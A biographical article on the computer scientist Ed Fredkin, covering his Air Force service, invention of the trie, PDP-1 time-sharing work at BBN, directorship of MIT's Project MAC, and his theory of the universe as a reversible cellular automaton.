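# Ed Fredkin: from Air Force pilot to MIT's Project MAC, digital physics and machine intelligence

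## From fighter pilot to programmer, 1934–1961

Edward Fredkin (1934–2023) was an American programmer, inventor and businessman. He became a full professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) without holding a degree, and directed Project MAC, MIT's computing research programme, from 1971 to 1974. He devised a way of storing words that search software still uses, invented a reversible logic element that is named after him, and argued for decades that the universe is a digital computation. People still read his views on machine intelligence because he came to the subject early and knew its founders well. He learned to program in 1956, worked alongside John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky from the end of that decade, and by 1963 was telling readers of a trade magazine that artificial intelligence would be a next step in evolution.

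Most of the detail about his early years comes from Fredkin himself, who loved telling stories. Documents and other witnesses confirm the outline, but he is the only source for most of the anecdotes.

### Caltech and the Air Force

Fredkin grew up in Los Angeles, the son of Russian immigrants. In *Oral History of Ed Fredkin* (Hendrie, 2006), he said he entered the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) with the worst high-school grades of anyone it had ever admitted. He did no homework, which he could make up for with tests in high school but not at Caltech. By the middle of his second year he had dropped all his classes, but he still sat the open-book physics final. He learned half the material from the textbook during the exam and, by his own account, got the top score in the class and about a D for the course. He left before Caltech could expel him. Leaving ended his draft deferment,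 and since he already knew how to fly, he chose the Air Force over the Army.

Sources give both 1952 and 1954 as the year Fredkin left Caltech for the Air Force, but only 1954 fits the other evidence. The Computer History Museum's *Ed Fredkin* says he left at 19, and he was born on 2 October 1934, so he did not turn 19 until October 1953. He also remembered attending Linus Pauling's freshman chemistry lectures in 1952–53, according to *Programmer of the Universe*, a biographical essay by the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram, who knew him for forty years.

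By the summer of 1955 Fredkin had qualified as a fighter pilot. He used the T-33 jet trainer for experiments. To fly weightless, he put a rubber eraser on the ledge above the instruments, flew an arc until the eraser floated, and then steered the aircraft to keep pace with it. If the eraser drifted towards him, he slowed down, and if it drifted away, he sped up.

Why he stopped flying is less clear. Wolfram writes that asthma had grounded him by 1956. Fredkin told Hendrie that he missed gunnery school because the Air Force wanted an extra year of service from everyone who went, and he refused. It trained him instead as an intercept controller, who watches a radar screen and directs a fighter by voice into position to shoot down a bomber. The two explanations may both be right, since Fredkin said he was still flying during the controllers' course and for a while afterwards at Eglin Air Force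 Base in Florida. His refusal could have started his move away from flying, and asthma could have grounded him later.

### SAGE and a year of training

The Air Force now meant to computerise the controllers' work with SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), an air defence system that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory was developing to combine data from many radars and direct fighters against Soviet bombers. In mid-1956 the Air Force sent a team from Eglin, including Fredkin, to Massachusetts to test it. About a month after they arrived, they learned that SAGE would not be ready for another year. The senior officers had already bought houses. Fredkin said they did not want to go back to Florida, so they argued for spending the year in training.

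Fredkin put the number of programmers in the world at about five hundred when work on SAGE began, and the project was training people with mathematics degrees to program as fast as it could. Its planners had estimated that the programming would take a thousand man-years. Fredkin later put the figure at more than 6,000 in his article "The Time Sharing of Computers" in *Computers and Automation* (1963). The training began with digital logic, the switching circuits that make up a computer, and by his account everyone else from Eglin dropped out within a week. He stayed for about a year and took every course on offer.

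Lincoln then gave him a desk job, chasing up weekly reports that the radar stations had failed to send. He told his new supervisor that the work was inappropriate for him, the supervisor went away, and Fredkin spent the rest of his service writing programs for whoever had a problem. During the flight of a Pioneer moon rocket, a computer at the Millstone Hill radar had to calculate how many small correction rockets the launch crew should fire, from none to eight, but it printed punctuation marks. Fredkin found that the program added its answer to the character code for zero, which gives the right character only for single-digit answers. The answer had come out at about 15 or 20, more rockets than the vehicle carried, so the sum was the code for a punctuation mark. He later adapted an IBM assembler (a program that turns symbolic instructions into machine code) to produce code for the radar's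 computer. He believed he was the first person to prepare programs on one machine for another, though the only source for this is his own account.

He left the Air Force in 1958 and stayed at Lincoln as an "administrative assistant", the only post the laboratory could offer a man without a degree. By then he had made friends with Marvin Minsky, a mathematician who was among the first to work on artificial intelligence.

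### The trie

Fredkin's first lasting idea also dates from Lincoln. A trie is a tree that stores words letter by letter, so that words with the same beginning share a path. Take CAR, CARD, CAT, COT and DOG. To store CAR in an empty trie, a program makes a branch for C, below it one for A, below that one for R, and puts an end mark on the R. CARD runs down the same three branches and adds only a D. CAT shares two letters and adds a T, COT shares one, and DOG shares nothing and starts a branch of its own. With asterisks for end marks, the result looks like this:

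```
start
├─ C
│  ├─ A
│  │  ├─ R *
│  │  │  └─ D *
│  │  └─ T *
│  └─ O
│     └─ T *
└─ D
   └─ O
      └─ G *
```

The five words have sixteen letters in total, and the tree stores them in ten nodes. Looking up CARD takes four steps, and would still take four if the tree held fifty thousand words. A search for CAP fails at the third letter because there is no branch for P. A search for CA ends at a node with no end mark, which means CA is only the beginning of a stored word.

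The drawback is the memory a trie uses, as the reference page *Trie* explains. In the simplest version, every node has a slot for each letter that could come next. With 26 slots each, the starting point and the ten nodes above need 286 slots but use only ten. On a computer with 4,096 words of memory, with one slot per machine word, five short words would fill about 7 per cent of the memory.

The amount of waste depends on the text. Some letters in English very often follow others, and this redundancy makes real words share more paths than random strings would. Fredkin's paper "Trie Memory", published in September 1960, investigated this with Monte Carlo simulations, running the method many times on randomly drawn data and measuring its performance. Wolfram reports that the test program was in FORTRAN for an IBM 709 and had 42 subroutines, 19 of them written specially for it.

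The name "trie" comes from "retrieval". Fredkin explained in a 2008 note that he had meant people to pronounce it "tree". The note appears in *trie* (Black, 2011), an entry in a US government dictionary of algorithms. R. de la Briandais published before him, describing such a structure at a conference in March 1959, and Fredkin cited that paper in his own. But Fredkin also listed his own memorandum on trie memory, dated 23 January 1959, so he probably had the idea independently.

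Almost nobody took up the trie at first. Fredkin told Hendrie that he looked for citations some years later and found none, and that in 1968 it was still "a totally dead idea". That slightly overstates the neglect, since D. R. Morrison published PATRICIA, which Black classes as a kind of trie, that same year. Tries suited machines with large memories, which people were not building in 1960. Wolfram first heard of tries in the late 1970s, in connection with spellchecking. They are now common in text search and bioinformatics.

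The trie led Fredkin to John McCarthy. Fredkin was looking for someone to criticise the idea, and people told him it resembled the work of an MIT professor who worked with lists. McCarthy had begun developing LISP, a programming language based on linked lists, in 1958. Fredkin found him at MIT and showed him the idea. McCarthy grew angry, then explained that he had thought of the same thing and never written it up. Fredkin told this story to Hendrie in 2006 and to Wolfram in 2014, and the two versions differ only in the building number and some incidental actions.

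### Licklider and the PDP-1

Fredkin next planned to start a company. He ordered a $50,000 desk-sized computer, the LGP-30, without having any money, and set out to find enough customers to pay for it. He said he worked from an alphabetical list, and the first name on it was Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), an acoustics firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts. There he met J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and vice president of the firm. Licklider proposed instead that BBN take the computer and that Fredkin come and teach computing to its staff, none of whom were computer specialists. Licklider in turn taught him how to conduct an experiment and reviewed the trie paper much as a journal referee would. Fredkin must have joined BBN by January 1959, because his memorandum on tries was a BBN document.

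Licklider also let Fredkin hire people. Fredkin brought in Minsky and McCarthy as consultants, and then found Gordon Bell, a young engineer who wanted to design computers. Licklider asked whether Bell was the best computer architect in the world. Fredkin couldn't say that he was, so he turned him away. Bell went to the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) and became one of its best-known designers.

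In December 1959, at a conference in Boston, Fredkin saw the prototype of DEC's first computer, the PDP-1. DEC had built it for a person to use directly at a screen and keyboard, whereas most large machines of the time ran queued jobs while their users waited elsewhere. Fredkin urged BBN to buy the PDP-1 for Licklider's research in psychoacoustics, the study of how people perceive sound. According to Wikipedia's *BBN Time-Sharing System*, DEC lent BBN the prototype early in 1960 and delivered the first production machine that November.

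Fredkin worked on the machine's character codes and its input and output, and he wrote an assembler for it, FRAP, which had to fit into 1,024 words of memory. An assembler often meets an instruction such as "jump to A" before the location of A has been determined. Assemblers usually handled this by reading the whole program twice. To get around the lack of space, FRAP read the program only once and punched its output onto paper tape as it went. Wherever it met an undefined name, it punched a pointer to that name's place in its table. By the end of the tape, the table was complete. The operator then turned the folded tape over and fed it in backwards, and each pointer now led to a finished entry. Programmers at MIT abandoned FRAP because it made the tape reader stop and start so violently that they feared it would damage the machine.

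### Time-sharing on a small machine

Time-sharing lets many people use one computer at once by giving each a short slice of its time in turn. In *Computers and Automation*, Fredkin presented it as an answer to a problem of cost. Researchers would benefit from constant access to the best machines, but buying each of them an IBM 704 would be too expensive, and one person at a keyboard needs only a small part of a big computer's capacity. In the type of system he described, the computer runs the first user's program for a "quantum" of perhaps 20 milliseconds, copies it to a disc or drum, brings in the second user's program, and continues through the other users before returning to the first.

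Fredkin credited McCarthy with the idea of time-sharing. In *Reminiscences on the history of time sharing* (1983), McCarthy dated his first thoughts on it to around 1955. He wanted a memory big enough to hold every user's program at once, which BBN could not afford at IBM's price of about a dollar a bit. Fredkin's contribution was to insist that a small, cheap PDP-1 would do. McCarthy recalled being surprised by the proposal, so this part of the story does not rest on Fredkin's account alone.

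The PDP-1 needed two additions, and the first was an interrupt. An interrupt lets the computer stop what it is doing when somebody strikes a key, note its place, collect the character and resume. Fredkin designed the PDP-1's version, which DEC called the "sequence break". Wolfram overstates Fredkin's role by crediting him with inventing what programmers would now call asynchronous interrupts. Fredkin himself praised the "most impressive" interrupt system that Wesley Clark of Lincoln Laboratory had designed earlier for the TX-2, and McCarthy remembered an interrupt package for the IBM 704 that already existed when he was trying to start time-sharing at MIT.

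The second addition, the memory swap, was more original. The PDP-1 kept its working program in 4,096 words of magnetic core memory. Reading a word from core erased it, so the computer normally wrote the same word straight back. Fredkin specified a magnetic drum, a spinning cylinder that stores data on its surface, with exactly 4,096 words around its circumference. During a swap, the computer used each memory cycle to read a word of the outgoing user's program from core and write the matching word of the incoming user's program, supplied by the drum, in its place. It sent the old word to a different part of the drum.

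Drums usually make a computer wait for the right spot to come round. Here there was no wait. If word 2,007 happened to be passing when the swap began, the exchange simply began at word 2,007 of core, and one revolution later all 4,096 words had changed places. Fredkin told Hendrie that a revolution took 20 milliseconds, or about 5 microseconds a word. In 1963 he put the limit at roughly 20 users. If all 20 wanted to compute at the same moment, with 20 milliseconds for each turn and 20 for each swap, a user would get a turn every 0.8 seconds. In practice most of them would be thinking or typing. (Wikipedia's article identifies the swapping drum as a UNIVAC FASTRAND with an access time of about a tenth of a second. That is five times as long as the whole swap, so it can hardly be the drum Fredkin described.)

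It took months of asking to get DEC to build the drum. Fredkin recalled that Ben Gurley, the PDP-1's designer, finally objected that nobody had given him a purchase order. By Fredkin's account, McCarthy then ran out of the room and got one from MIT, Fredkin telephoned Licklider for another, and Gurley had both within about fifteen minutes. McCarthy, in a drier account, also wrote that Fredkin talked Gurley into building it. Hendrie pointed out to Fredkin that Gordon Bell did the detailed design.

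Fredkin left BBN before the system was running. In 1961 he and a colleague, Roland Silver, quit to move to Brazil, but they dropped the idea when the Brazilian president they admired resigned. BBN did not want them back, so Fredkin started a company after all. McCarthy took over the technical direction of the system one day a week, and Sheldon Boilen wrote the software. *Time Sharing Debugging for a Small Computer*, a 1963 conference paper by McCarthy, Boilen, Fredkin and Licklider, described the system.

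According to Multicians' *History*, MIT's Compatible Time-Sharing System served four users in a demonstration in November 1961, swapping programs to tape, before the BBN system was finished in September 1962. BBN then made little use of its system. Few people at the firm needed a computer, and McCarthy complained that BBN did not even fix the bugs. Fredkin conceded in 1963 that an ordinary PDP-1 could meet the demand there and was cheap enough to run for one person at a time. He still thought the trial had taught its builders that a shared computer needs protection in the hardware itself, or one user's faulty program will damage everyone else's.

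## A company, a professorship and Project MAC, 1961–1974

### Information International

Fredkin named his new company Information International Incorporated (III). Sources differ on when it began. The Computer History Museum gives 1961, the year he left BBN. Wolfram cites a 1964 business proposal in which III described its growth from "a one-man operation", a stage he dates to 1962. DECUS (1963), the society of DEC's computer users, listed Fredkin as "then BBN" for the term starting in March 1961 and as its president, from III, in October 1962. He probably started as a lone consultant in 1961 and had a proper company a year later.

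Fredkin had some bank loans, consulting work from DEC and a tiny office in Maynard, Massachusetts, where DEC was based. Roland Silver, who had quit BBN with him, soon left. By Fredkin's account, the two friends had so much to talk about that they got nothing done. Then the oceanographer Henry Stommel asked Fredkin to program a PDP-1 to display ocean currents, using a model of vortices. The contract, with the oceanographic institute at Woods Hole on Cape Cod, was worth $10,000.

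Woods Hole also gave III its main product. The institute's current meters used tiny lights to record the speed and direction of a current on 16 mm film, and its staff had built a machine to read the film. Fredkin looked at the machine and told them it would never work, and some months later they called to tell him it had failed.

Fredkin's own film reader was a projector working in reverse. He rented a projector that could advance one frame at a time and replaced the bulb behind the film with a photomultiplier, a tube that turns faint light into an electrical signal. He then pointed the lens at the PDP-1's display. When the program lit a point on the display, the lens focused that light onto one spot of the film, and the photomultiplier measured how much came through. Since the program set the position of the point, each measurement gave the darkness of a known place on the frame. A program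 could scan the whole frame this way, or use each measurement to choose where to measure next.

Ben Gurley, the PDP-1's designer, built the circuit that connected the tube to the computer. The tube needed an unusual socket, so Fredkin asked a former colleague to take one quietly from the stores at Lincoln Laboratory until his own order arrived. When people at Lincoln found out what the socket was for, they told him they had pointed a similar device at a computer screen to read film of a radar tracking an incoming missile, but couldn't make the software work. III got a contract for that too. The socket story comes from Fredkin, who told it to Wolfram in 2014, but a patent titled "High-Speed Film Reading" documents the machine.

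By 1964 III was doing about $1 million of business a year. Minsky and McCarthy sat on its board and consulted for it. Besides its work on film, its projects included a new version of LISP, time-sharing, a display system for the world's oceanographic data, and "inductive inference on sequences", which meant getting a program to find the rule behind a series of letters and continue the series.

### Gurley's murder and the share offering

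Gurley had left DEC to join Fredkin, in 1962 according to *The PDP-1 and Other 18-Bit Computers* and in 1963 according to the Computer History Museum. On 7 November 1963, somebody shot Gurley dead through his dining-room window in Concord, Massachusetts, as he was about to sit down to dinner with his wife and seven children. Police arrested a DEC engineer Gurley had recently complained to them about. Fredkin hired a private detective to help with the case, and a court eventually convicted the engineer, who had probably also shot and wounded another DEC engineer a few years earlier.

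Fredkin called Gurley's murder the greatest tragedy of his life. When Wolfram asked why he had left III, he usually answered, "I had a partner who died". That answer is incomplete, because he ran the company for more than a year after the murder and stepped down as chief executive only in 1965. Wolfram guesses that Fredkin had wanted III to build computers designed by Gurley, and that Gurley's death left the company making film readers instead.

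Fredkin was still chairman when III filed to sell shares to the public on 26 November 1968. III described a programmable film reader as its main product to date, but had no orders for one at the end of October. It had orders for a new microfilm reader and had not yet delivered any. It planned to spend the money from the sale on optical character recognition, software that reads printed text, which never became a great success.

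The filing also recorded that Fredkin owned 57.7 per cent of the company. After trading began on 8 January 1969, his stake was worth more than $10 million on paper, and the whole company more than $17 million. He sold his shares about two years later and used some of the money to repay a personal bank loan. According to Wolfram, the rest lasted him most of his life, through a long run of business failures. In 1970 he bought Mosquito Island, about 125 acres in the British Virgin Islands, partly because he expected a nuclear war and assumed the fallout would not reach it.

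### What Project MAC was for

Project MAC grew out of time-sharing work by Fredkin, McCarthy and Licklider at BBN and by others at MIT. In the autumn of 1962 Licklider became the first head of the computing office at the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), and he came to MIT to find out who wanted ARPA funding. Robert Fano, a professor of electrical engineering, chose the name, wrote the proposal in a week and became the first director. Work began in the spring of 1963 under a first contract of $2,220,000, according to MIT's *Fact Sheet on Project MAC* (1964).

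MAC stood for both "machine-aided cognition", the project's purpose, and "multiple access computers", the means. The project aimed to find out how computers could help people with creative work in research, engineering, management and education. MIT expected the person to supply imagination and judgement and the computer to supply calculation and fast retrieval, much as Licklider had proposed in 1960 under the name "man-computer symbiosis". By January 1964 the project had an IBM 7094 and forty teletypes, almost all on the MIT campus, and up to 24 people could use the computer at once. Fredkin, Gurley and Minsky all belonged to the project's first steering committee.

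Fredkin also traced the project to an evening in 1961. He, Minsky and McCarthy had gone to Los Angeles for a meeting, and McCarthy, who had failed to get tenure at MIT, had an interview at Caltech. They were free that evening, and Fredkin suggested visiting somebody interesting. They telephoned Linus Pauling, who was out, and then the physicist Richard Feynman, who invited them over.

The talk turned to artificial intelligence. Minsky described a student's program for symbolic integration, which finds the integral of a formula as another formula rather than a number, and McCarthy explained how a computer could do algebra. Feynman then brought out a calculation almost fifty pages long. He, a graduate student and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann had each done it, and no two of their answers agreed. As Fredkin remembered it, Feynman had concluded that nobody could expect to do that much algebra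 correctly.

Minsky and Fredkin planned a "mathematical laboratory", a computer system that would do such algebra for its user, and divided the work between them. Feynman was sure that nobody could type mathematics, so Fredkin took on handwriting recognition, which he later called the one bad idea in the plan.

Fredkin described the origin of the plan in a footnote to his 1963 article on time-sharing, so the account does not depend only on his memory fifty years later. It is less certain how much of Project MAC came from the plan. Wolfram reports that the original proposal was for a mathematics system and that MAC first stood for "Project on Mathematics and Computation". MIT mentioned neither in its fact sheet and described a project centred on time-sharing. The evening with Feynman seems to have led to one branch of the work, the Mathlab group. The group produced MACSYMA, a symbolic algebra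 program that Minsky's students and their own students wrote in LISP. Wolfram used it for physics calculations from 1976.

### A professor without a degree

By 1968 Licklider was director of Project MAC. He and Minsky persuaded MIT's electrical engineering department to take Fredkin as a visiting professor for a year. The move was short, because III's address in its share filing was 545 Technology Square, the building that housed Project MAC.

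Fredkin invented a freshman course called "Problem Solving". He told Hendrie that at MIT he had tried to teach students to solve problems in subjects they didn't know, the skill that had got him through his Caltech physics final. In one of his favourite exercises, a person can cure anyone who is sick by touch, and the students have to decide how the world should be arranged to make the best use of this. Fredkin's own answer was a transport system that moved millions of people past the healer.

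The students' reviews were unexpectedly good. MIT also needed professors who could take formal responsibility for research grants, since government money for computing was growing quickly. At the end of the academic year, MIT made Fredkin a full professor with tenure. The Computer History Museum's *Edward Fredkin* says he started as a full professor in 1968, omitting the visiting year. Wolfram notes that MIT was hiring a few other computer scientists without doctorates at the time, though Fredkin, who had no degree at all, was an extreme case.

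### Running Project MAC

Fredkin succeeded Licklider as director in 1971, a year after the project had lost its artificial intelligence researchers. Minsky's AI Group had been receiving about a third of Project MAC's ARPA money, according to *A Marriage of Convenience*, a student history of the split (Chiou, Music and colleagues, 2001). The group had its own computers and time-sharing system, and its hackers wanted a machine to themselves. In 1970 it became a separate AI Laboratory. Chiou and colleagues found that the two sides had drifted apart for years and hardly needed each other any more, with no single quarrel behind the split.

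Project MAC still had 325 people in the year to June 1972, more than half of them students, by Fredkin's count in *Project MAC Progress Report IX* (1973). They worked in nine research areas, from automata theory to computer graphics and educational systems. The following year he regrouped the work into four divisions: Fundamental Studies, Computer Systems Research, Programming Technology and Automatic Programming. The headcount fell to 294 that year and to about 275 by the end of 1973.

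ARPA funded the basic programme throughout, and the Office of Naval Research oversaw its contracts. The National Science Foundation supported the theoretical work, while military agencies and, by 1973, IBM contributed smaller sums. Fredkin listed these sponsors in his prefaces without giving amounts. He also had to report directly to ARPA, as in his three-page summary for its *ARPA Contractors Meeting* (1974).

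The biggest change of these years was the end of Project MAC's work developing Multics, the large time-sharing system it had begun in 1964. Fredkin reported in *Project MAC Progress Report X* (1973) that the computer maker Honeywell had announced it would sell Multics as a standard product and had taken over its maintenance and development. The systems division changed from a programming team into an academic group. The number of professional programmers fell from about 28 in 1967 to six, while the number of students rose from two in 1966 to 23. Much of the students' research was about protecting information on a shared computer, which Fredkin had pointed out as a weakness after the BBN trial.

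Automatic programming replaced Multics as the project's main effort. The researchers wanted a system that would write a program from a description of what the program should do, and they began with business data processing, such as inventory control. A user would first tell the system, in conversation, what information the business needed to process. The system would then design the data files and programs to do this at the lowest cost, and write them in PL/I, a programming language for IBM's machines. The group was trying three methods for the design stage. One left the decisions to the user and estimated the cost of each choice, another searched for a good design using rules of thumb, and a third used integer programming, a mathematical method for finding the best combination of whole-number choices.

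All this required the system to have knowledge of the business as well as of computers. *Project MAC Progress Report XI* gives the example of a program that sells tickets. If the seats are reserved, the program has to keep track of each one, but if they are unreserved, it only needs to count how many tickets it has sold. William Long, one of the researchers, was looking for a way to have the system determine automatically which was needed.

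Another researcher, Ashok Malhotra, wanted to know what managers would ask such a system. He invented a company with rising sales and falling profits, told several businessmen to pretend that he was a computer holding its records, and let them question him. Two thirds of their questions were about what data existed or how it was organised, and the other third were requests for the data or for figures calculated from it. He then put a manager at a keyboard in another room, rephrased the typed questions where necessary, and fed them to a small question-answering program.

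In *Project MAC Progress Report XI* (Fredkin, 1974), the Automatic Programming Division described its business as the "replacement, rather than the augmentation, of programmers". Ten years earlier, MIT had presented Project MAC as a way to help people think. Fredkin was the director responsible for the report, but the wording may not be his own, and another division continued to make tools for human programmers. The goal was still far off. At the end of 1973, nobody in the group was actively working on the generation of algorithms, one of the six lines of research into which it had divided its planned system.

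Project MAC continued to collaborate with the AI Laboratory after the two separated, and they developed the PLANNER language jointly. Fredkin considered PLANNER and CONNIVER, which both came out of MIT's artificial intelligence work, the two most promising languages for putting knowledge into programs. By 1972, MACSYMA could factor polynomials in several variables, and a year later people were using it at MIT and elsewhere in the country.

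### IBM's money and Future Systems

Fredkin told Hendrie that while he was director, John Cocke, a computer designer at IBM, came to him worried about a huge secret project there and asked for MIT's help. The two institutions were on bad terms after a fight over the patent for magnetic core memory. Fredkin said he negotiated a deal under which IBM gave him, in essence, $5 million over four years to spend as he liked. In return, IBM could license MIT's computer science inventions at an agreed royalty and get advice from MIT's professors. MIT's provost took a share of the money, and Fredkin later had to go back to IBM because nobody had thought of paying the professors. Fredkin listed IBM among Project MAC's sponsors in 1973, but the $5 million is his own figure.

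Fredkin took 23 people to IBM's research centre at Yorktown, New York, where they heard 36 one-hour presentations in a week about Future Systems, a computer line intended to replace everything IBM made. One of its goals was a machine that would keep running while its owner replaced the processors, the disk drives or even the operating system. About half the visitors were excited and wanted to help. Fredkin decided that it was "a form of group insanity" and began telling people at IBM that they would end up with no product.

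This annoyed IBM enough that it arranged a debate in its boardroom between Fredkin and Bob Evans, who led the project. At the end Emanuel Piore, the founder of IBM's research division, told Fredkin that it was IBM's company and asked him to stop talking about killing the project. Fredkin agreed. He said IBM cancelled it two weeks later, and he took the credit: "I killed the largest computer development project in the world." His own story gives a reason to doubt this, since Cocke told him as they left the boardroom not to worry, because the project would fall over of its own weight.

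### The Army to End the War

In 1972, while the Pentagon was paying for most of his laboratory, Fredkin started a group called "The Army to End the War". It came out of his problem-solving course and treated the Vietnam War as a problem to be solved. The plan was for citizens to organise and threaten a run on the banks unless the government stopped fighting. Wolfram, who tells the story, remarks that this did not fit well with the project's funding. ARPA was still paying for the research at the end of 1973.

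### Two views of the director

*Edward Fredkin, MIT professor and Project MAC luminary, dies at 88*, an obituary from Project MAC's descendant, MIT CSAIL, credits him as director with "spearheading efforts to develop and improve computer time-sharing systems." His own progress reports make this doubtful. Multics was almost finished when he took over, and under him the project handed it to Honeywell and moved on to other work. The description fits his work at BBN ten years earlier much better.

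Wolfram, who went through Fredkin's papers, concluded that Fredkin was not "very central to the intellectual activities around Project MAC". Fredkin's archive from the period contains a lot of administrative material, and his name appears only occasionally in the technical record. HAKMEM, the AI Laboratory's well-known collection of 191 mathematical and programming tricks, includes two of his.

Some of Fredkin's contributions would not have left a record. Gerald Sussman, an MIT professor who was a student there at the time, told MIT CSAIL that he often walked into Fredkin's office when he was stuck and came out with several new ideas. Most of them were not good, Sussman said, but some were "spectacularly good", and he could always come back the next day for more. In 1974 Fredkin gave up the directorship and went to Caltech for a year to work with Feynman.

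## Digital physics, reversible computing and the later posts

When Fredkin went to Caltech in 1974, he already thought the universe was a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change step by step according to one rule about their neighbours. This theory is a form of digital physics, the view that space, time and matter ultimately consist of finite, discrete information processed by a rule. His best-known invention, the Fredkin gate, came out of his attempts to make the theory work.

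### The universe as a grid of cells

The earliest detailed version of Fredkin's digital physics is "Thinking about New Things", an unpublished 25-page paper from 1969 that Wolfram found in Fredkin's archive. In it, Fredkin admitted that he knew "very little about modern physics". He suggested that the universe might be a simulation on a giant computer, and space a three-dimensional grid of "spatial automata". If so, physicists could run the right rule on digital hardware instead of building particle accelerators. He put the cost of a machine with 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 cells at $50 million, or five cents a cell.

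He also began listing possible rules. In the simplest one-dimensional case, each cell is 0 or 1, and its next value depends on its current value and those of the cells on either side. Three cells can form eight patterns, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Fredkin kept only those that treat left and right alike, because the universe has no preferred direction. The rules also had to stay the same if all the 0s and 1s were swapped. Under these conditions, the results for 000, 001 and 010 determine all the others, which leaves 2³ = 8 rules. Although he could have run all eight on a computer, he tried to work out by reasoning what each would do, and reached no particular conclusion.

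Fredkin's theory had grown by the time Wright (1988) profiled him for *The Atlantic* in *Did the Universe Just Happen?* In Fredkin's universe, an electron is a pattern of bits, and when it moves, only the pattern moves. Wright compared this to football fans holding up coloured cards, who can slide a picture across the stadium without leaving their seats. Fredkin found it hard to believe that a finite volume of space could hold an infinite amount of information, as it would if the exact strength of a field took infinitely many digits to write down. He argued that people would never notice the universe advancing in steps because their own perception runs on the same clock.

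### Objections and answers

Philip Morrison, a physicist at MIT, apparently told Fredkin's students that of course Fredkin thought the universe was a computer, because he was a computer person, and that a cheese merchant would think it was a big cheese. Fredkin's background might explain his belief without making it false. Fredkin thought his background was an advantage. He told Wright that for many years nobody else had combined the same interest in physics with such close experience of computers.

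Wolfram's objection is more serious. He told Fredkin "countless times" that twentieth-century physics ruled out a fixed grid of cells as the basis of the universe. Relativity has no preferred state of rest, but a grid would provide one, since an observer could be moving or still relative to the cells. By Wolfram's account, Fredkin never really answered. Every few years he announced progress, such as having "found the electron", but when Wolfram asked for details and pointed out the problems, Fredkin changed the subject. Wolfram has a rival theory, in which the structure of space changes, but his objection does not depend on it.

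Fredkin knew that his view seemed incompatible with both relativity and quantum theory, according to a 2002 column in Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine. Quantum mechanics gives only probabilities for many events, whereas the current state of a cellular automaton determines exactly one next state. Fredkin answered, as Einstein had, that the apparent randomness reflects our ignorance of the causes. He argued that information flows into every part of space from all directions, so an observer inside the system could never know enough to predict the details. He called this "unknowable determinism".

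A 1964 result by the physicist John Bell poses a problem for this answer. Bell showed that hidden causes acting only locally cannot reproduce all the predictions of quantum mechanics, and experiments have since agreed with quantum mechanics. He assumed that experimenters' choices of what to measure are independent of the hidden causes. In a fully determined universe those choices might not be independent, but few physicists accept this way of avoiding his conclusion.

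Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, raised the problem of an infinite regress: if matter consists of information, something must carry the information, and something must run the computer. Fredkin replied that the kind of computer makes no difference, because the same rule would produce the same patterns and the same people whether the machine was electronic or built of sewage pipes. Those people could never discover what the machine was, any more than a program can examine the hardware it runs on. This answer stops the regress but makes the computer untestable. Charles Bennett, another IBM physicist, told Wright that physicists find it heretical to place anything physical out of reach of experiment.

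The London Review of Books noted in 1989 that the controversial part of Fredkin's view was his insistence that the universe is a computer. He could have avoided much of the controversy by claiming only that it behaves like one, but he refused because he thought that physicists who described laws without explaining what enforced them were accepting "a form of mysticism".

### The mod-2 rule

Fredkin's favourite example of a simple rule with rich results was the mod-2 rule. Each cell is 0 or 1, and its next value is the sum of its four neighbours (above, below, left and right), modulo 2. In other words, it becomes 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if the sum is even. (Wright describes a version that also counts the cell itself.) Here is what happens to a single 1, with dots for 0s:

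```
step 0         step 1         step 2
. . . . .      . . . . .      . . 1 . .
. . . . .      . . 1 . .      . . . . .
. . 1 . .      . 1 . 1 .      1 . . . 1
. . . . .      . . 1 . .      . . . . .
. . . . .      . . . . .      . . 1 . .
```

At step 1, the four cells next to the original 1 each have one neighbour that is 1, so they become 1. The centre has none and becomes 0. At step 2, the centre has four neighbours that are 1 and the diagonal cells have two. Both numbers are even, so these cells are 0. Only the four cells two places from the centre in a straight line have an odd number, so they become 1.

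The single 1 has become four copies of itself, and larger patterns copy themselves too. After 2, 4, 8 or any other power of two steps, the grid holds four copies of the starting pattern, shifted that many cells up, down, left and right. The copies no longer overlap once the shift is at least as wide as the pattern.

This rule cannot run backwards. On a grid without edges where every cell is 1, each cell has four neighbours that are 1, so the whole grid turns to 0. A grid of all 0s also stays at 0, so nobody looking at one can tell whether the previous grid was all 1s or all 0s.

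Fredkin made the rule reversible by adding the value the cell had one step earlier:

next value = sum of the four neighbours now + the cell's previous value (modulo 2)

Adding the same bit twice gives 0 modulo 2, so the equation also works with past and future exchanged:

previous value = sum of the four neighbours now + the cell's next value (modulo 2)

Suppose the grid was blank before step 0. Step 1 looks the same as before, but step 2 now has five 1s, because the centre gets back the 1 it had at step 0. To recover step 0, the computer adds up the neighbours at step 1, which gives the four outer 1s, and then adds the grid from step 2. The outer 1s cancel, leaving the single 1 in the centre. The computer has to keep two successive grids instead of one. The same method works with any rule about the neighbours.

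Fredkin said his interest in reversibility went back to 1961, when code he was playing with on the PDP-1 unexpectedly drew something close to a circle. He later found that the program was reversible, because each new point depended on the two before it. Wolfram points out that others had studied reversible cellular automata since the 1950s, but doubts that Fredkin knew this.

### 1961 or 1969?

Fredkin told Wolfram that he had also simulated the mod-2 rule in 1961. Wolfram accepted this date in the historical notes to his book *A New Kind of Science* (2002), but after going through the archive he decided it was "almost certainly not correct".

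The 1969 paper is his main evidence. Fredkin did not use the term "cellular automaton" in it, although the term was well established by then, and he worked out his eight rules by hand as if he had never run one. The mod-2 rule first appears in a June 1970 report by Roger Banks, an MIT student. Fredkin had challenged Banks to find a two-state cellular automaton that could carry out any computation, and Banks soon found one. Banks's report included a history of the field that did not mention Fredkin, and the report mentioned him only in connection with the mod-2 rule.

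Wolfram therefore suspects that Fredkin came to the rule in 1969 or 1970. Fredkin may have been thinking of "munching squares", a similar-looking display that was probably running on the PDP-1 by 1962 but is not a cellular automaton. Wolfram also suspects that Fredkin did not run cellular automata himself until about January 1982, when the two met at a gathering on Fredkin's island. Fredkin showed him a program that copied the screen, shifted the copies one pixel in each of the four directions, and combined them modulo 2.

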